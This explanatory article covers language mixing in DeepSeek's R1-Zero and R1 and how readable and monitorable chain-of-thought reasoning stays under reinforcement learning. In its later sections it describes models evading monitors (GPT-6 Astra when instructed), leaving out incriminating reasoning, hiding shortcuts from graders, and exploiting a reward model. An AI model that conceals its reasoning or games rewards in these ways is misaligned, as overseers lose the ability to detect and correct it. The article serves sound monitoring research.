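To measure how switching to English affected accuracy, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when it answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the MATH problems but rose on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination.

Wang and colleagues found that restricting three of the small models to the script of the question had little effect on their accuracy on logic puzzles in Chinese and English. In some cases, reasoning in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi questions by 44% to 115% compared with unrestricted reasoning, but this shows the benefit of using a well-learned language rather than of mixing two. Both papers cite Logic-RL, a 2025 project by Xie and colleagues, which found that mixed-language answers to logic puzzles were less accurate.

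These experiments restricted models that had already finished training. A model that has learned to use English terms may do worse when it is kept from using them, even if it could have learned to reason equally well in Chinese. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may have lowered accuracy.

They also blocked or forced language switches one at a time at selected points, let the model finish, and recorded whether its final answer became right or wrong. They then trained a small network to predict which switches would help. Using its predictions to control the model's language raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on the MATH problems and 2.9 points on the entrance examination questions. The gains varied widely across five ways of dividing the questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

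Changing a single word can change the rest of a long chain of thought, whatever language the word is in. A stronger version of this experiment would also replace words with synonyms in the same language. If those replacements changed the final answer as often, the language of the word probably didn't matter.

The most direct test would be to repeat R1-Zero's training several times from DeepSeek-V3-Base, with and without a reward for keeping to one language. If mixing languages is useful, the runs without the reward should consistently develop it and reach higher accuracy. If mixing is noise, both groups should be equally accurate, and the amount of mixing should vary from run to run. Mixing can spread even if it doesn't help, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so an irrelevant Chinese phrase in a correct English solution also becomes more likely.

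### The language consistency reward

DeepSeek ran a smaller version of this test. To keep R1's reasoning in one language, it had added a third reward to those for correctness and format:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 380 of the 400 words in a chain of thought are in the target language, the language reward is 0.95. The loss of 0.05 is small compared with the 1 point for a correct answer, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify small differences. Suppose all 16 answers are correct and in the required format, and 15 of them get the full language reward while one gets 0.95. The mixed-language answer then has an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 correct ones.

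DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned to imitate R1's answers. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as reinforcement learning continued, but with it the model kept to one language throughout. The reward left the model's score on a mathematics benchmark about the same and slightly lowered its score on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people found text in one language easier to read.

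The mathematics result suggests that mixing languages made little difference there, which fits the noise reading. The coding result allows for a small benefit from mixing, but it could also arise because programming terms are often English and a reward for Chinese words might discourage a model from using them. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite the performance loss as evidence about DeepSeek-R1, but the experiment was on the 7-billion-parameter model. That model had already been trained on reasoning that DeepSeek had filtered to remove mixed languages, whereas R1-Zero started directly from pretraining.

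Filtering left the small model few examples of language mixing to copy from its SFT data, yet it mixed languages more and more during reinforcement learning. Outcome reward can therefore undo a habit of keeping to one language, even after SFT has taught it.

### How DeepSeek made R1 sound human

For R1, DeepSeek wanted reasoning that users would find natural and engaging, and described its motives as mainly "product-driven". It produced the cold-start examples from R1-Zero's own answers:

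1. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning questions, and R1-Zero answered each one several times.
2. Filters kept answers that were correct and readable, and removed repetitive or mixed-language text.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style.
4. A language model used their versions as examples to rewrite more of it.
5. People checked the results.

DeepSeek also had V3 translate the reasoning into the language of the question and write a full solution to come after it. For these solutions, DeepSeek instructed V3 to stay faithful to R1-Zero's reasoning and not to add steps of its own.

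One of DeepSeek's later training examples for R1 has a conversational tone. It begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and continues "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." R1-Zero's "aha moment" excerpt starts more formally, like a written solution.

DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should. It says the vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. A "Hmm" in R1's reasoning is weak evidence that the model is hesitating, because DeepSeek chose examples that sounded that way. The "wait" in R1-Zero's reasoning, by contrast, came from pretraining and became more common without anyone editing the text.

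The rewriting may also have removed something useful. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", but gives no example of a method that people would not have used.

### What the human style cost

The table follows R1 through its four stages. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate versions.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1: cold-start SFT | Dev2: reasoning RL | Dev3: larger SFT | R1: final RL |
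|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base, not R1-Zero, on a few thousand cold-start examples. Dev1 had never been through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so its lower AIME score doesn't show that the human style damaged R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the cold-start set. Dev1's 59.0% is still a large gain over the base model's 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training.

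Dev1 also did better than R1-Zero at programming, scoring 57.5 against 50.0 on LiveCodeBench, so the cold-start examples did not make the model worse at every kind of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning then raised Dev2's AIME score most of the way back to R1-Zero's. For Dev3, DeepSeek returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 contained reasoning from the first reinforcement learning stage, again without mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. R1 therefore got R1-Zero's methods only from training text, not from R1-Zero's weights.

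The final stage added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and produced the largest gain on ArenaHard. DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In a longer run, the model's reward for helpfulness kept rising while its performance in programming contests fell, a sign that it had learned to exploit the model that scored it.

R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but 9.3 points lower on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA gap would be only 1.8 points with R1-Zero's score from the first version of DeepSeek's paper.

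The language reward seems an unlikely cause of the olympiad result. It could have stopped R1 from using English on Chinese problems, but Li and colleagues found that R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero on Chinese questions. R1 also lost points on GPQA, which is in English, and their test found no switching by R1-Zero on English questions.

Several other differences could explain the lower scores. R1's training took about 41,000 GPU-hours, less than half of R1-Zero's. R1's first reinforcement learning stage did not use the doubled length limit that R1-Zero had towards the end of its training. R1 also had to learn to write, chat and avoid harmful answers. DeepSeek did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much the human style itself lowered the scores.

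### The fate of each trait

| Outcome in R1-Zero | Trait | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Mathematical notation and textbook phrasing | The "aha moment" excerpt |
| Kept | General knowledge | MMLU: 87.1 before, 88.8 after |
| Kept | Chinese and English as working languages | DeepSeek's description; tests by Li and colleagues |
| Amplified | Reflective wording | Five to seven times as many reflective words, partly because answers grew longer |
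| Amplified | Recall of little-known facts | SimpleQA: 20.1 before, 30.3 after |
| Eroded | Following instructions | IF-Eval: 58.6 before, 46.6 after |
| Possibly eroded | Keeping to one language | DeepSeek reports mixing; Li and colleagues found it in 10.9% of answers to Chinese questions, with no reliable figure for the base model |
| Never present | A consistent conversational manner | DeepSeek added it for R1 |
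| Never present | Training to refuse harmful requests | No safety reward; refusals untested in DeepSeek's safety report |

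## How readable reasoning stays as outcome training grows

Most of R1-Zero's reasoning was still recognisable English or Chinese after 10,400 training steps, although its reward did not depend on readability. This matters beyond R1-Zero because developers now use chains of thought to check what their models are doing. Poor readability is one of several ways a chain of thought can fail as a check.

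### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow a chain of thought. Faithfulness is how far the text reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the text, often another model, can predict or detect what the model does. Each can fail while the other two hold:

- **Legibility.** A model answers an English question with sound reasoning in Chinese. A user who reads only English can't follow it, but the text may record the real steps, and a monitor that knows Chinese can use them.
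- **Faithfulness.** Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". The models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times, so the stated reasons probably did not decide the answers. The text was still easy to read, and a monitor could have predicted each "yes" from it.
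- **Monitorability.** Suppose a coding agent writes that it will set an option to 0 to make a test finish, and this is its real reason. If the option also turns off a security check and the monitor doesn't know that, the monitor misses the danger, although the text is clear and true.

Faithfulness is the hardest to measure, because researchers cannot fully read a network's internal computation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an indirect test that Anthropic used in April 2025. The researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

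These figures may understate faithfulness. Exame also reports work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

### Why outcome reward does not protect readability

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, sets out the main argument. In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, information for each token passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from an upper layer can get back to a lower one only through a token that the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

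This guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues rely on pretraining to make it understandable, because pretraining gives a model a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use words much as people do.

R1-Zero wrote readable text because its base model had learned from human text. It would have earned the same reward if it had reached the same answers through unreadable symbols inside the required tags. Korbak and colleagues warn that models may drift away from legible text if developers greatly increase outcome training.

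Without a reward for readability, reasoning can become less readable, but only if something also makes less readable text more successful, or at least more frequent.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, lists several possible reasons why a model's reasoning might become less readable. A length limit encourages the model to compress its reasoning, and ordinary language is not the most compact way to write it. Random noise in the training updates could slowly change the wording. Training on the final answer can also affect the reasoning before it, since the same weights produce both.

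Training probably put little pressure on R1-Zero to be brief. DeepSeek set a maximum length but did not reward short answers, and the model's answers grew about eightfold.

A model could also develop a private shorthand by accident. GRPO reinforces every expression in a correct answer, even one that did not help, and the model might then learn a use for that expression.

R1-Zero's starting weights and its training on its own answers helped keep its text close to human language. The model could already write and interpret familiar words, but it would have had to discover by chance how to use a new symbol. Suppose a new symbol helps only if the model writes it in the right place and later interprets it correctly, and each happens by chance once in 1,000 attempts. If the two are independent, both happen once in a million attempts, or about five times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers.

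This calculation implies that a sudden switch to a private code is unlikely, but it has little bearing on gradual change. A model could drop articles, then shorten common phrases, then leave out explanations. Each new version would save tokens, and the model could understand it immediately. Pressure for short answers would therefore be more likely to produce clipped notes at first than a new language.

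The usefulness of human concepts is a weaker reason to expect reasoning to stay readable, because a model can keep a human concept and stop using the human word for it. AlphaZero's network, for example, represented versions of human chess concepts as numbers, not words.

The readability of R1-Zero's reasoning therefore depended mainly on the model it started from and how far training moved it from there. The KL penalty did little to limit that movement.

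### Agents that start without a language

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied two agents that had no human language to start from. The agents played a reference game, in which they exchanged symbols so that one could identify something only the other could see. Their reward depended on whether they succeeded.

Most of the languages the agents invented worked almost perfectly, but people could not interpret them. They were also not compositional, meaning that the parts of a message had no stable meanings of their own. For example, with three colours and four shapes, two agents could assign a separate symbol to each of the 12 combinations and earn the full reward without a symbol for "red".

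Kottur and colleagues made the languages more human-like by restricting how the agents could communicate. In the example, agents with only seven symbols would have to combine them, and could do so with one symbol for each colour and one for each shape. Restrictions may have the opposite effect on a pretrained model. Its language already combines words this way, so a length limit mainly encourages it to drop words that help human readers.

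*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes an intermediate case, in which agents learned to negotiate from a large collection of human conversations. They negotiated much better when they were trained to achieve their goals, and chose their words to do so, than when they imitated likely human wording. The paper leaves for future work how to make the agents' language more varied "without diverging from human language".

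Later research found a similar risk in language models. Korbak and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 as evidence that models trained with outcome rewards can drift away from legible English.

A reasoning model is like the agents in a signalling game in one important way: the reader whose understanding affects the reward is not a person. Only R1-Zero had to use the intermediate steps it wrote. But the agents in Kottur and colleagues' game had to invent the meaning of every symbol, while a pretrained model starts with meanings for about 100,000 tokens and habits for combining them. Although the games show that outcome reward does not create human language, they are poor evidence of how quickly it would make a model lose a language it already has.

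### Attempts to make the language drift

*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a report from a research mentorship programme, directly tested several pressures on language models. The researchers used GRPO to train two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to imitate R1. A language model rated the legibility of the two models' answers from 0 to 100.

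The most effective way to produce strange text was to raise the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. At a temperature of 1.5, with an added reward for varied output, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gradually inserted more stray tokens into its answers to school arithmetic problems. "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" were among the most common. The model's accuracy rose or stayed the same. The stray tokens seemed to contribute nothing, and the calculations between them remained readable.

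On a larger and harder set of problems, the model learned to write some stray tokens even without the reward for variety. It still wrote them after training, when the researchers lowered the temperature to 1.

To test pressure for brevity, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model a target length and usually used this reward:

reward = correctness − 0.002 × |target length − actual length|

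Correctness is scored 1 or 0, and length is measured in tokens. An answer 500 tokens from the target length loses 1 point, as much as it can gain by being correct.

The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of problems with 10-token and 500-token length targets. When the target was 10 tokens, it used about 270 and reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. In a longer run with a 50-token target, the model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. In another run, the researchers gradually lowered the target and allowed a margin of 50 tokens. Answers shrank to about 180 tokens and remained generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

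The model therefore lost reasoning when it had to be brief, and the researchers found no good example of a compressed private language that still worked.

They also reversed the usual KL penalty so that the models were rewarded for moving away from the reference model. The models often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added a long string of random or repeated characters. This was an easy way to differ more from the reference model without changing the useful part of the answer.

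These results support the view that a working private code is hard for a pretrained model to develop. However, the runs were short compared with R1-Zero's, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The models also started from R1's edited reasoning. One reader of the report predicted that longer training would teach models to make some use of stray tokens because they were already there.

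Another reader described a less controlled case. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model forecast events and lost reward when its reasoning was too short or too long. Its text became strange when the target length was longer than the reasoning it could usefully produce, perhaps because it needed filler to reach it. The reader had deleted the logs, so nobody can check this explanation.

### How legible current reasoning is

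In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured legibility in larger models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and from 0 to 4 on coverage. The legibility score required the text to be in the language of the prompt. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer.

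To check the scoring, the researchers damaged good chains of thought. They encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense or switched languages every few words, and the legibility scores dropped to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing important steps lowered the coverage scores.

They then scored correct answers to difficult questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. R1 got 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. The lowest scores among the five models were 97.3% and 95.3%, both for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The grader found that only R1 switched languages, occasionally into Chinese. R1's reasoning also sometimes left out most of the necessary calculations.

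R1's score is weak evidence about the effects of outcome reward alone, because DeepSeek edited R1's training examples and rewarded the model for keeping to one language. Emmons and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, and they left out wrong answers, where confused or repetitive text may be more common.

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, shows how easily a measurement of legibility can go wrong. It compares R1's answers from two hosting companies, Novita and Targon, using Targon answers from an earlier experiment. Each set had three answers to each of 100 difficult science questions, which were asked without their usual answer choices. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

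| Result | Novita | Targon |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 2.28 | 4.31 |
| Chains of thought scoring 5 or more | 0.5% | 34.9% |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 0% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| Incorrect answers | 28.8% | 40.3% |

If both companies ran the same model, R1's training cannot explain the difference. The post suggests that Targon had set the model up incorrectly. Some of the Targon text was complete gibberish, and 71% of the answers with scores of 7 or more were wrong. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

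Illegible passages therefore did not give R1 an advantage over readable reasoning. They might still have been better than no reasoning at all, but nostalgebraist did not test this. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its API, so nostalgebraist had no official version to compare with.

The two studies also used different scales and graders, so their scores are not comparable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) considers another kind of reader, a weaker model that monitors a stronger one or learns from its reasoning. Text that suits such a model may still be hard for a person to follow.

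### Monitorability and the amount of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations to test how monitorability changes as a model receives more reinforcement learning. In some, the researchers change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to determine which method the model used to solve a problem, or whether it misbehaved.

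The overall score combines the monitor's ability to catch what it should with its ability to avoid false alarms. For the evaluations that change the prompt, *Monitoring Monitorability* uses

score = *S* × √(*N*₀ × *N*₁)

*N*₀ is the share of answers to the original prompt that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. *N*₁ is the same share among answers to the changed prompt that do not show the behaviour. *S* measures how much of the prompt's effect the monitor detects.

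A model may choose a hinted answer for reasons other than the hint, so calculating *S* requires an estimate of how often the hint made the difference. Suppose the model chooses the answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the cases where the model chose that answer with the hint present. A monitor that flags at least 71% of all those cases gets an *S* of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.6 / 0.71, or about 0.85. If *N*₀ and *N*₁ are both 90%, the second monitor's overall score is 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77.

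The researchers tracked this score during two large training runs, one for o3 and one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose considerably at first and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a notable drop in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. The changes largely followed the length of the reasoning. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability at that scale, but cautioned that two runs are not much evidence and that larger ones might have a different effect.

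The early rise makes sense if longer reasoning gives a monitor more information. If so, outcome reward can improve monitorability without directly rewarding it, as long as writing more steps helps the model succeed.

The tests do not show whether the text became harder for people to read. The monitors were OpenAI models, which might interpret another OpenAI model's habits better than a person or an outside model would. The tests did not include R1-Zero. The closest model tested was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from DeepSeek's R1 series, which had a balance of monitorability and reasoning length similar to o3's.

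OpenAI also trained a series of models with different amounts of pretraining and then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some differences between the models may be due to chance.

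### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, which defines this decline as the chain of thought containing less incriminating information about misbehaviour.

Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the decline. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

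OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. The reported problem is mainly missing relevant information in the reasoning rather than strange language, so a test of legibility alone could miss it.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, and that overall it violated safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

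Astra is also much better at controlling how its reasoning looks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports how often three OpenAI models obeyed when told to alter their reasoning, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI had earlier treated the lack of this ability as reassuring, in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

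The models may also differ in pretraining data, size and architecture, so the increase does not show that reinforcement learning alone caused the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This allows more computation between written tokens, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text.

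The safety experts Fortune describes feared that other companies would take looping further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They did not necessarily think that looping had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

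OpenAI separated some of these factors in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write in their chain of thought. Better next-token prediction by the base model and some architectural changes improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

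Pachocki and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they caution that a model able to alter its reasoning does not necessarily intend to deceive.

Pretraining on human text gave R1-Zero a readable language, but better pretraining can also reduce how much a model needs to write down. A model pretrained on more human text may therefore write reasoning that is still readable but less complete.

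### Objections to relying on the text

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might choose an earlier checkpoint. The researchers do not recommend protecting the chain of thought in every case, because training that shapes the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model safer.

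They also acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore not strong evidence that a model is safe.

Another objection is that readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or an explanation. The institute notes that models from the same family may have the same blind spots.

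In OpenAI's 2025 tests, monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. The institute's opposite result shows that this benefit is not guaranteed. Developers would need to test each pairing of model and monitor, preferably with monitors from other companies.

One commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* argued that researchers put far too much work into chains of thought and that a dangerous model would not announce its plans. Another view in the comments is that strange text is harmless because it has a structure people could learn. That may be true of a consistent private language, but people would need time to learn it, and a monitor has to work while the model is running. The stray tokens in the small-model experiments did not seem to have any such structure.

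### What the remedies preserve

Some remedies keep the text readable, and others keep it informative. The table separates these effects.

| Remedy | Readable form | Informative content |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for using one language | Direct benefit | No direct benefit |
| Fine-tuning on human-style reasoning | Direct benefit | No direct benefit, and the style can mislead |
| Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning | No direct benefit | Removes a reason to leave things out |
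| Smaller model with longer reasoning | Not measured | Higher monitorability in OpenAI's tests |
| Reward for reasoning that predicts the output | No direct benefit | Direct benefit |

DeepSeek's language consistency reward measures the share of words in the target language, so a model can earn the full reward with fluent English that omits the real reason for its answer. Fine-tuning on human-style examples has the same limitation. R1 picked up "Hmm" from its examples, so the word doesn't necessarily indicate doubt.

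If a grader penalises a chain of thought for mentioning a shortcut, the model can improve its score by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. *Monitoring Monitorability* says that OpenAI puts no direct pressure on the style or content of the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes one incentive to conceal information but does nothing to stop the language from drifting.

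The two approaches conflict, because a language consistency reward puts direct pressure on style. The risk is probably small when a program only counts words in the target language, since the model can usually earn the reward by translating. A reward for reasoning that looks careful or harmless would be riskier, because the model could earn it by changing what its reasoning reveals.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding informative content directly. After the usual training, they add a stage that increases the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. For a given question, this is

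*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, *H*(*Y*) is one bit. The reasoning provides that whole bit if it always reveals which answer will follow, and none of it if the same stock phrases come before every answer.

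Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models that had been deliberately trained to give less informative reasoning. It restored most or all of the lost monitorability. In models without this damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor, as Bakker and Anwar (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

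*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three other ways to train for monitorability: SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's output. During reinforcement learning, another language model judges the answers, so the trained model may learn that judge's preferences. The researchers therefore evaluate the results with three monitors.

Mutual information does not measure whether a person can read the text. If a model wrote one meaningless symbol before every "yes" and another before every "no", the symbols would provide the full bit of information about the answer. A model trained this way would still depend on its pretraining, or on a separate reward such as DeepSeek's, to express that information in human language.
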